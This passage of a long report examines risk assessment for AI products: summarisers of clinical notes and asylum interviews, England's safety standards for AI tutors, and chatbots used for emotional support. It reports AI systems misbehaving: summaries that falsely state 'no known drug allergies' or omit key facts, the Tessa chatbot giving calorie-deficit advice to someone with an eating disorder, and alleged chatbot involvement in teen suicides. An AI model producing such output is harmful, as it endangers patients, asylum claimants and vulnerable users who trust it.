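| Considerable | One patient has a severe injury but should soon recover, or several have lasting minor injuries |
| Significant | One patient has a lasting minor injury, or several have brief ones |
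| Minor | One patient has a brief minor injury or some inconvenience |

The five likelihood levels are very low (under 1%), low (1–10%), medium (10–60%), high (60–90%) and very high (over 90%). The percentages measure how often an error occurs in the notes, not how often it harms a patient.

### One hazard: a missing allergy

Suppose a patient tells her GP that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the note leaves this out. Months later another doctor sees no allergy on her record and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. She could die, so the severity is major.

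In a hypothetical year, 1,000 patients mention a serious drug allergy that isn't yet on their record, and the software omits it from 50 notes. That is 5%, a low likelihood on the scale above. If doctors later prescribe the drug to 4% of those 50 patients, two people receive a medicine that could kill them.

One control is a separate allergy field that the software must fill in with the allergy, "none" or "not discussed". The last option is important because software without it may enter something false when it has to fill the field. Wael Salloum, a cofounder of an AI company, told MDedge about summaries that stated "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. A false "none" is more dangerous than a blank because a blank might prompt the next doctor to ask.

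Suppose the new field cuts omissions from 50 notes to ten, and the GP notices half of those before approving the note. Five notes, or 0.5%, would still be wrong, which lowers the likelihood to very low. The severity stays major because the new field doesn't make an allergic reaction milder. About one patient every five years would receive the wrong drug.

The organisation then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The log should record who accepts it and why, along with the assumptions behind the rating. Here the weakest assumption is that GPs catch half of the omissions. If they caught none, the remaining risk would double.

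Some controls fail together because they rely on the same record. If a consultation note omits an allergy, prescribing software that relies on that note won't warn the doctor. Asking the patient about allergies before every new prescription is a better backup because it doesn't depend on the note.

### How a grid can mislead

A grid can rank risks in the wrong order because each level covers very different outcomes. On the severity scale above, "major" includes both one death and two severe injuries with quick recoveries. If one fault has a 12% chance of causing the two injuries and another has a 9% chance of causing the death, the grid ranks the injuries as the greater risk, because their likelihood is medium and that of the death is low. Most people would first fix the fault that could kill someone.

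Grids also hide uncertainty. A test of 25 notes with no errors is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from zero to 11%, which covers very low, low and the bottom of medium. The person filling in the grid has to choose one level, and a manager who later reads "very low" can't tell whether it is based on 25 notes or 25,000. Grids also don't show improvements within the lowest band. Cutting the share of notes that list the wrong allergy from five in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would save lives in a large health service, but the rating would stay the same.

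Grids are useful for sorting a long list of hazards because teams rarely have good figures before launch. A doctor, an engineer and a manager can all use a grid to discuss the same list, and a rating of "low" implies less precision than an invented 3.7%. However, teams should not accept a serious risk just because of the square it falls in. For serious hazards, the log should include a range and its source next to the rating, such as "0–11%, from 25 notes".

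### Asylum interviews: the pilot

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches and summarises the government's information about the claimant's country.

An omission from an asylum interview summary can be at least as serious as one from a medical note. Suppose a woman says the police arrested her twice, and the summary mentions only one arrest. If she later mentions the other, a caseworker who relies on the summary may think she has changed her story. The Home Office could then refuse her claim and return her to the people she fled.

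The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots. The summariser's pilot ran in two eight-week phases in 2024 and recorded 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes less on average (32%) to review transcripts. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups, though the evaluation doesn't give the sample size.

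Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked all of them and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The Home Office can therefore learn little from the pilot's finding on decision quality about what happens when caseworkers also receive the faulty summaries.

Even after this screening, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is probably six people, since the evaluation's survey had only 26 replies. Some users also complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left these references out of the pilot to keep the tool simpler.

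The country-information tool saved caseworkers 37 minutes a case. They had to open the full document before relying on it. Users said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of queries.

### What happened after the rollout

The Home Office gave the interview summariser to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. In October, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published a critical report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on parliamentary answers, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The report says both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

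Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the initial check. In a second stage, the specialists examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Open Rights Group notes that both figures are well above the pilot's 9%.

The comparison is rough because the two tests differ. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports the later rule from a freedom of information reply. A summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores two or below for factual consistency. They also score whether it omits the most important facts, but a low score on that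 doesn't by itself make a summary fail. The newer test may therefore pass summaries with omissions, which were the most common errors in Asgari's clinical notes.

Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 checks covered 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office hasn't said how many summaries it produced, so the estimate assumes about 70,000 in four months, based on the average number of cases. If the 203 were a random sample, the first-stage failure rate would be between about 16% and 28% whether the total was 10,000 or 70,000, so the small share is not a problem for measuring the error rate. But checking a sample protects only the claimants whose summaries are in it, and specialists, who checked every summary in the pilot, now check almost none.

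Anna Turley, the minister responsible, wrote in August that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used", according to Illingworth. He adds that claimants may correct the interview record but can't see the summary.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. It also questions whether the tools save time overall. Average monthly decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Many other things affect the number of decisions, so the drop doesn't show that the tools slowed the work, but it also doesn't support the claim that they sped decisions up.

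### The Home Office's position

The Home Office's main defence is that the summariser only assists caseworkers. Alex Norris, then the minister, told Parliament in April that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). In another answer, Norris said AI does not make asylum decisions. A further Home Office written answer, *Asylum*, says the Cabinet Office reviewed and agreed the methods used to evaluate the tools.

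Norris said that the Home Office had never given claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. In June, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates access to official information, ruled that the department could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots, partly because the information concerned government policymaking (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

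Illingworth sees a contradiction between the time saved and the promise that caseworkers read everything. The 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing the transcript, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. That may be too strong, because a caseworker could read the whole transcript once and later use the summary as a reminder, and some users in the pilot described it as a refresher. The Home Office could settle the question by recording how much of each transcript caseworkers open before they decide.

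The argument that nothing has changed for claimants is weaker. A caseworker's own notes can also contain mistakes, but the caseworker has to read the interview to write them. According to a legal opinion for Open Rights Group, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, these tools create new text instead of just organising the original.

### What reviewers can and cannot see

Both the NHS and the Home Office rely on a person to catch the software's errors. NHS England tells users to review and approve every output, but it also lists *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, as a risk.

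The doctors in Asgari's study checked notes in much better conditions than a GP has between appointments. They were looking for errors, and their software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the transcript. Even so, each note needed two doctors, with a third to settle disagreements. The study didn't measure how many errors a GP would catch during an ordinary working day.

Software can help reviewers find invented statements. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags suspicious sentences in medical summaries. It caught 73 of the 83 sentences that clinicians marked as hallucinations. Omissions were harder because the clinicians didn't agree on which ones mattered. On one set of short notes, the system's error rate on omissions was 6.7% by one clinician's judgement and 21.0% by another's. Each set had only about 15 documents, so these figures are imprecise.

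The asylum tool provides some indirect evidence about whether reviewers notice errors. Illingworth reports that caseworkers sent seven complaints about summaries to the inbox for them in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries, a 15% failure rate would mean 1,500 bad ones. Some caseworkers probably noticed errors and didn't report them, but the gap is so large that many may not have noticed.

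A reader is more likely to spot an error if it leaves a trace in the text. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Example | Can a reader spot it without the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A note lists a penicillin allergy and a prescription for amoxicillin | Usually |
| Reversed fact | "No chest pain", for a patient who reported it | Only if another part of the note disagrees |
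| Plausible invention | A follow-up appointment that nobody arranged | Rarely |
| Omission | No mention of a second arrest | Almost never |

Errors in a summary are harder to notice when it is well written. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, finds that AI-drafted notes score well for organisation and that reviewers often prefer them, although they can contain errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment. A GP who approves a note straight after the appointment can check it against memory, but a doctor who reads it a year later can't, and neither can a caseworker who didn't conduct the interview.

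Links from each sentence to the transcript would help reviewers catch inventions and reversed facts, but not omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source and check that the summary includes each important fact. In an asylum interview, that means every arrest, threat and injury. The claimant could check this better than anyone, but only if the Home Office disclosed the summary.

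Checking also takes time, which a developer should subtract from the time the tool saves. MDedge cites a study at the University of California San Diego in which doctors spent longer on patients' messages when they used a language model to reply. Reviewers can save some effort by looking where errors are most likely. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits, suggests that different types of error tend to appear in different parts of a summary. It also found that individual errors had little potential for harm on average.

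An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two of them check the same summaries separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors and so probably finds about half of all errors, which would make the total about 30. Together the two found 25, so they missed about 5. The number missed will be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as omissions are.

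A more direct test is to deliberately leave facts out of sample summaries and count how many of the omissions caseworkers notice. If they notice only four in ten, the Home Office should use that figure when it rates the remaining risk, and should fail any summary that omits a key fact.

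## AI tutors in English schools

An AI tutor often has to withhold the answer, even though leaving out something important would be a failure in a summariser. If a pupil types in a homework question and a chatbot returns a perfect solution, the pupil may copy it down and learn nothing, so even a correct output can do harm.

England's Department for Education published the first version of its safety standards for generative AI products in schools and colleges, *Generative AI product safety expectations*, in January 2025. That version set outcomes and left the methods to suppliers. On 19 January 2026 the department added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation, which list phrases that a tutor shouldn't use. The standards are non-statutory (Chantler-Hicks, *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*).

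### How purpose decides which standards apply

Under the current version of the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a supplier first states what its product is for, including the subject, the learners' ages and whether they have special educational needs. It then picks one or more of eight use-case categories. The examples in this table are invented.

| Category | Example | Do the pupil-facing standards name it? |
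|---|---|---|
| 1. Content creation and delivery | Lesson-plan generator | No |
| 2. Personalised learning and accessibility | Reading course that adapts to each pupil | Yes |
| 3. Assessment and analytics | Essay marker | No |
| 4. Digital assistant | Maths tutor | Yes |
| 5. Research and writing aid | Essay planner | Yes, except for cognitive development |
| 6. Learner engagement and interaction | Moderated group project | Yes |
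| 7. Administrative and management | Letters to parents | No |
| 8. Other | Whatever the supplier describes | No |

The categories are a guide, because each list "is not limited to" the ones it names. The pupil-facing standards apply if pupils use the product. An essay marker that sends its comments straight to pupils should therefore meet them, even though no list includes category 3. The omission of research and writing aids from the cognitive standard's list is odder, since a tool that drafts essays can do more of a pupil's thinking than almost any other. That standard should also cover these aids when pupils use them.

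There are 13 standards, counting the statement of purpose and the choice of category. Five don't apply to a lesson-plan generator that only teachers use.

| Standard | Lesson-plan generator for teachers | Tutor for pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and use case (two standards) | Category 1 | Category 4, and perhaps 2 |
| Filtering | Not required | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and misspelt words |
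| Monitoring and reporting | Not required | Log prompts and replies, and alert staff |
| Security | Resist jailbreaks and unauthorised changes | The same |
| Privacy | Assess data risks and explain what the product collects | The same, in language that suits the child's age |
| Intellectual property | Get permission, usually from the school, before training a model on a teacher's work | Get a parent's permission before training on a child's work |
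| Design and testing | Test with a realistic range of users | The same, with children taking part |
| Governance | Assess risks and handle complaints | The same |
| Cognitive development | Not required | Give hints before answers, and report pupils who hand over their thinking |
| Emotional and social development | Not required | Don't imitate a person, and limit time on the product |
| Mental health | Not required | Detect distress and direct the pupil to human help |
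| Manipulation | No flattery, false confidence or steering towards paid options | The same |

Suppliers have read the standards this way. 2Simple's *Purple Mash AI Alignment with DfE Generative AI* marks the cognitive, emotional and mental health standards "Not applicable" because only teachers use the tool. Teachmate (2026), whose platform for teachers has more than 380,000 users, says the filtering standard doesn't apply to it.

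The exemptions make sense because a teacher who asks for a complete lesson plan is saving time on a task they already know how to do. But a teacher's tool can still harm pupils. If it puts the wrong formula in a worksheet and the teacher misses it, 30 children may learn the mistake. None of the 13 standards is about factual accuracy. The closest requirement is that a product should "consistently perform as intended", so a supplier has to set its own accuracy objective.

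A new feature can move a product from one column to the other. If the lesson-plan generator gains a button that lets a class chat with the finished lesson, it becomes a product for pupils, and all five of the missing standards should then apply. The department expects suppliers to review a product's stated purpose whenever they add a feature.

### When a correct answer does harm

By default, a tutor should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. If a pupil asks it to solve 3x + 5 = 20, for example, the tutor first asks what the pupil would try. If the pupil has no idea, it might ask how to get rid of the 5. Once the pupil reaches 3x = 15, it asks for the next step. It shows the full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". To keep pupils from slipping into another mode where solutions are easier to get, the product has to make switching slow or require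 a teacher's approval.

The tutor must also report *cognitive offloading*, which means pupils letting the software think for them. The department lists signs such as clicking a button to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box or accepting an auto-complete suggestion that fills in most of the answer. Teachers should receive regular figures on how often pupils ask to offload their thinking and how often the tutor allows it.

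These signs are easy to count but can mislead. A pupil who drafts a paragraph in a word processor and pastes it in will look lazy, while one who copies an answer by hand from ChatGPT on a phone will look hard-working. The standards don't define a genuine attempt either. If a pupil answers x = 15, they may have forgotten to divide by three, or they may have typed the first number they saw to unlock the solution. A tutor can tell the two apart only by asking how the pupil got the answer.

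Withholding worked examples may sometimes be bad teaching. In a 1985 experiment by John Sweller and Graham Cooper, algebra students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster than students who had practised by solving problems themselves. The department allows exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge, but a pupil new to a topic needs an example more than one who is revising it. A sensible exception would let the tutor work through 2x + 3 = 11 in full and then make the pupil attempt 3x + 5 = 20 alone.

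### The experiment in Turkey

The best-known evidence that answers can harm learning comes from a Turkish secondary school. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment there with nearly 1,000 pupils in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops.

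During practice, the control group had only textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

| | Practice score, compared with the control group | Exam score, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
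| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative, so if the control group averaged 60 marks in an exam, a 17% drop would mean an average of about 50. Many pupils just asked GPT Base for the answer. They also didn't realise they had learned less, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the harm.

Developers should judge a tutor by how well pupils do later without it. Even GPT Tutor, with its far better practice scores, did not raise exam results. A developer who measured only practice would have judged both versions a great success.

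The experiment can't separate the benefit of giving hints instead of answers from the benefit of supplying the tutor with correct solutions. GPT Tutor had instructions to withhold answers, but teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and advice on common mistakes. GPT Base had to work out the solutions itself and often got them wrong, so its pupils may have done badly partly because they copied errors.

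Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. This removes one cause of the harm but may make the other worse, because pupils have less reason to check an answer that is nearly always right.

### What newer trials found

Research has grown quickly since then. The number of studies that could show cause and effect rose from 20 in March to 52 in November, according to the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford University. The review warns against generalising from these studies to American schools as a whole, and only five of the new studies of AI for students took place there.

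Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned* describes a 2025 trial in Britain in which the company, which runs a maths platform, compared three kinds of help for 165 pupils over seven weeks. When pupils got a question wrong, they received a fixed hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. With either kind of tutor, pupils got the question right on more than 90% of second attempts. According to *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, pupils helped by the AI tutor did 5.5 percentage points better on new problems than pupils helped by human tutors.

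That is encouraging, but Eedi calls the trial small and not definitive. More importantly, a human tutor approved every message from the AI before a pupil saw it, so the result applies to a supervised tutor. Most of the saving from an AI tutor would come from removing the supervisor. Eedi's *Launched* describes a follow-up trial that is also due to include human review. A larger trial, *Bridging the Gap*, is due to cover about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes during the 2026–27 school year.

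A less favourable study, published on 1 December 2026, found that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool struggled to give good feedback. The study recruited its students at a single English college. *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报, reports that AI might help students keep trying at hard problems, but that human teachers were better at helping them master the problems and at easing stress.

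Results also vary with the product and the learner. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. In the first, a little AI maths practice seemed to help struggling pupils in the middle years of school. In the second, an AI assistant made university students less engaged and lowered their grades.

Older kinds of software have stronger evidence. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) tested Maths-Whizz, which adjusts the level and order of exercises, with 10,369 pupils in 63 English primary schools. The Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the trial, reports that pupils made an extra month's progress on average, and those eligible for free school meals made two. Pupils used the program for 32 minutes a week, less than the recommended 45 to 60. But they couldn't persuade it to do the exercises for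 them, as they might with a chatbot, so the trial is weak evidence about how well chatbots would work.

The government isn't waiting for the larger trials before testing AI tutoring tools, which it says could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year (Chantler-Hicks, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that human tutors fear the tools will lack human oversight. The tutors have jobs to protect, but their objection has some force because the British result came from an AI tutor with human oversight.

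### Dependence, distress and persuasion

The other new sections cover how pupils feel about the tutor and how it influences them. Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, gave reasons for all four new sections in January 2026 (Phillipson, in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*). The standards set no pass marks, so the tests in the last column are illustrations.

| Section | Reason given | Possible objective |
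|---|---|---|
| Cognitive development | Pupils learn when they make a real effort before getting help | In 500 simulated chats with a pupil who keeps demanding the answer, no more than 10 full solutions before a real attempt |
| Emotional and social development | Software that mimics people can lead children to trust it and confide in it too much | No claim to have feelings in 1,000 replies to lonely or affectionate messages |
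| Mental health | High-profile cases have raised fears of a link between conversational AI and self-harm | A hard gate: every clear mention of suicide leads to human help and an alert |
| Manipulation | Children shouldn't spend longer on apps than their education requires | No reply in 500 chats tries to keep a pupil who wants to stop |

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Phillipson said experts and research supported the concern about human-like software, but she named no study, and the four new sections of the standards cite none. Bastani's results fit the cognitive section well. The case for the other three sections rests more on precaution. That is a fair basis for protecting children, as long as suppliers and officials later check whether the rules work.

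An AI tutor shouldn't seem like a person, so it should say "this system generates suggestions" instead of "I think". It should have no name or character that suggests a personality, except in a short exercise such as role-play in a language lesson. It also shouldn't draw pupils into talking about their feelings, and should remind them that AI can't replace human relationships. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* checks the company's own spoken maths tutor, Skye, against all 13 standards. Because Skye has a voice and a first name, it looks like a borderline case under the rule against seeming like a person. A supplier could test whether a name matters by giving one group of pupils a named tutor and another group a nameless one, then comparing how much personal information they share.

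Products also need time limits that a pupil can't bypass. At the limit, the session ends and stays locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. The standards don't specify how long the limit should be. A limit that suits a seven-year-old in class could lock out a 17-year-old on the evening before an exam, when no teacher is available to reset the session. Developers should count such lockouts as over-refusal.

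An AI tutor should match its response to the strength of the signs of distress it detects. It can point the pupil to a support page when the signs are weak, and should also alert the school's *designated safeguarding lead*, the member of staff responsible for protecting children from harm, when they are stronger. Its reply must never encourage secrecy. The filtering rules likewise require suppliers to adjust for age and need, but they don't specify how many wrongful blocks are acceptable when, for example, a history tutor has to discuss the Holocaust.

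The rules on manipulation ban flattery, guilt, false confidence and peer pressure such as "Your peers have already completed this task". They allow small rewards like a completion badge, but this may change because ministers now worry about platforms that use game-like features to increase screen time, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026).

### Monitoring and privacy

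A tutor has to monitor what pupils write before it can alert anyone. The standards require it to log prompts and replies, record how long each pupil uses it, and look for warning signs such as late-night use, despairing phrases and mentions of depression. Teachers should also see how much each pupil engages with the tutor on a personal level, but not the content of those exchanges. For example, a teacher might learn that a boy has started confiding in the tutor, but not that his parents are separating.

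The same document tells suppliers to store as little data as possible, restrict access to authorised staff and use the data only for its intended purpose. Deleting conversations quickly may destroy evidence that a child was in danger, but keeping them all creates a detailed record of children's worries that could leak, as AI Dungeon's stories did. The standards don't set a retention period. One reasonable policy would be to keep ordinary conversations for a few weeks and flagged ones for as long as the safeguarding lead needs them.

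Monitoring can also change what pupils are willing to ask. The privacy code for children's services, which the department cites, says children should know when someone is monitoring them. But a girl who knows the biology tutor may report her might not ask it about contraception.

False alarms carry a cost in staff time. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils who each use the tutor five times a week, and one session in 1,000 contains a real cause for concern. Suppose the detector catches 80% of those sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Each week:

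- **Real concerns flagged:** 5,000 × 0.1% × 80% = 4
- **Real concerns missed:** 1
- **False alarms:** 4,995 × 2% ≈ 100

At ten minutes each, the 104 alerts would take about 17 hours a week. The safeguarding lead would soon start skimming them, and could miss one of the four that matter. A pupil writing about depression for a psychology essay would set off the detector as easily as one describing their own. The department says reports on prohibited content shouldn't burden staff too much, but it sets no maximum number of alerts. A supplier should agree a maximum with each school, and measure how many real concerns the detector misses when alerts are kept within it.

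### What pupils wanted

The department consulted more than 1,000 young people before the update. Phillipson said they valued personal attention from teachers and time with friends, and wanted AI to support those relationships without replacing them. The non-profit Connected by Data reported on the discussions. On its website, Davies writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that pupils suggested a "schools mode", an idea reflected in the rule against full solutions. They also wanted proof that tools are safe, accurate and fair before schools use them. They expected the government to provide that assurance and wanted a say in it.

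Pupils' support makes the hints-first rule easier to defend, since they are the ones it will frustrate. It doesn't show that the rule improves learning, and pupils who support the rule in a discussion may want something different the night before homework is due.

### Cost and compliance

Much of the cost of meeting the standards is fixed, which is hard on small suppliers. A company needs child mental health expertise, a published crisis protocol, a plan for measuring its product's effect on children's development, alerts, dashboards and a data protection assessment. If these cost £100,000 a year (an invented figure), a supplier with 1,000 schools would pay £100 per school and one with 20 schools would pay £5,000.

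Proving that a tutor doesn't harm learning costs even more. For a trial with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each of two groups needs roughly this many pupils:

**n = 16 / d²**

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A trial needs about 1,600 pupils in each group to detect a difference of 0.1, and more if it assigns whole classes. Few small companies could afford this, but they could share a trial or build a narrower product. If a tutor offers fixed hints and has no open text box, pupils can't confide in it or get it to write their essays. A supplier that can't afford to detect when a child is in crisis shouldn't sell a tutor that offers children open conversation.

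There are no public figures on how many products comply. When the update appeared, Davies suspected that many tools in use or on trial in schools would fail to meet it, partly because developers build them on general models that tend to flatter users and answer quickly. Suppliers' own checklists can't establish whether products comply. The EDDS Institute told Parliament that certification schemes rely heavily on suppliers' documents and that there is little independent checking of how products behave.

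The meaning of the standards is also unsettled. In *Call for Submissions*, the University of Oxford and the department invited the public to design imaginary products that meet the standards, break them or raise real doubts about how to interpret them. By then, companies had been trying to follow the standards for eight months.

The government now proposes to certify products itself. Participation could become a legal requirement if too few suppliers join (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). Under the plans, companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children" (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). A week after the proposals came out, the minister responsible, Paul Waugh, said that schools should not use AI chatbots (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). He presumably meant general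 chatbots, since his department plans to try out AI tutors.

Certification will need pass marks, because nobody can test whether a supplier has "minimised" a risk. Inspectors could hold the same few hundred conversations with every tutor, posing as pupils who beg for answers, want a friend or mention self-harm. They should keep some of the conversations secret and change them each year, or suppliers will train their tutors to pass the test.

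## Chatbots used for emotional support

An AI tutor for schools should discourage pupils from confiding in it, but many people confide in other chatbots. A few of these are designed to help people with a mental illness. Others are general chatbots whose developers may have expected people to use them for writing essays or computer code.

### Tessa's dieting advice

Psychologists designed the chatbot Tessa, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), to help prevent eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the original version could give only replies people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said the team chose this design because AI wasn't ready for these users. A randomised trial of Tessa involved 700 women, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National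 Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*.

In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers, so people were no longer using the product the psychologists had tested. Cass says its contract with NEDA covered the change. NEDA says nobody told it about the change and that it would have refused.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people like her. It soon told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Becker's reports that it also suggested weighing herself weekly and measuring her body fat with calipers. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization her screenshots.

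A doctor might give the same advice to a patient who needs to lose weight, but for many people with an eating disorder, counting calories and checking their bodies are part of the illness. Maxwell said that a focus on losing weight "really fuels" it. An underweight user could treat a deficit of 1,000 calories as a target approved by a charity she trusts. Most general safety tests would miss this because the advice was polite and conventional, and Tessa also warned against losing weight too fast and suggested seeing a professional.

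NEDA needed an objective based on its own users, for example that Tessa never gives anyone a calorie limit, a weight-loss goal or instructions for measuring their body. That objective should be a hard gate. A second objective should cover what Tessa does say, because a chatbot that avoided every mention of bodies would pass the first. Tessa failed to respond when Gizmodo typed "I hate my body".

NEDA had an early warning in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders charity reported that Tessa had told her to swap crisps for "healthy" snacks. Cass says this reply was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it, so it seems nobody kept a reliable record of which replies the experts had approved. NEDA could have required Cass to get its approval for any change, and run the same few hundred test prompts after each change.

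NEDA was also closing its telephone helpline after more than 20 years, so people lost both services when it withdrew Tessa. It later said that these were separate decisions and that it had never meant to suggest Tessa could replace human contact. An organisation that moves people from a human service to a chatbot should keep the human service running until it has shown that the chatbot works.

### Uses outside the stated purpose

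ChatGPT is a general assistant, and Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Neither company sells its product as therapy, but both have faced lawsuits over users who confided in their chatbots.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Fortune (2026) reports that he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, and that other families brought claims. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle several of these cases without admitting liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No court therefore decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

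CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, say ChatGPT guided him to the decision. This is an allegation, though some accounts state it as fact, including the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release by the law's sponsors. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, partly in ways the company could not have foreseen. In October 2026 the campaign group Tech Justice Law filed three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

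Developers of general chatbots can foresee that some users will talk about suicide, whatever the courts decide about individual deaths. OpenAI describes its baseline safety measures for suicide and self-harm as "longstanding". A developer that set objectives only for its product's stated purpose might test thousands of coding questions but no messages from a teenager who can't sleep and has stopped talking to friends.

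The EU's rules start from the provider's stated purpose and add foreseeable misuse, while California's start from what the product can do. *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243; California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and video-game characters that can't discuss mental health or anything outside the game.

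### Finding out what users do

Before launch, a developer can do the kind of user research Google recommends. After launch, it can use software to sort conversations by topic and keep only the totals, so that staff don't have to read the conversations. Complaints, app reviews and usage patterns such as long late-night sessions also help. Surveys can show why people confide in a chatbot but will probably undercount those who are ashamed of doing so.

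Reading a small sample of conversations isn't enough to detect or measure rare uses. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a team would have to read that week's conversations from about 2,000 random users to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such user. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its true value, the team would need conversations from about 64,000 users. Only software can process that many, and users should know that their conversations are analyzed this way.

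### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published its own figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, had outside mental health experts review the guides, and used software to look for these signs in real conversations. The last column of the table is based on 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society gave at the time.

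| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The rows can't be added together because some people appear in more than one. In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes hints of suicidal thoughts. Distress exists in every society, and the figures don't show that ChatGPT causes it. They also leave out anyone who is in danger but doesn't say so.

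Small errors in detection can greatly change such figures. Suppose the true share of users with signs of suicidal planning is 0.05%, and the software catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.11% of everyone else. It would then report:

**0.05% × 80% + 99.95% × 0.11% ≈ 0.15%**

If two-thirds of the detected cases were false alarms, the real number of people would be 400,000 instead of 1.2 million. The real number could also be higher than 1.2 million if the software missed many cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't publish the rate of either error. It also warns that later measurements may not be comparable because it keeps revising its definitions. If the reported share fell to 0.10%, outsiders couldn't tell whether fewer people were in danger.

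### Rare events in a large user base

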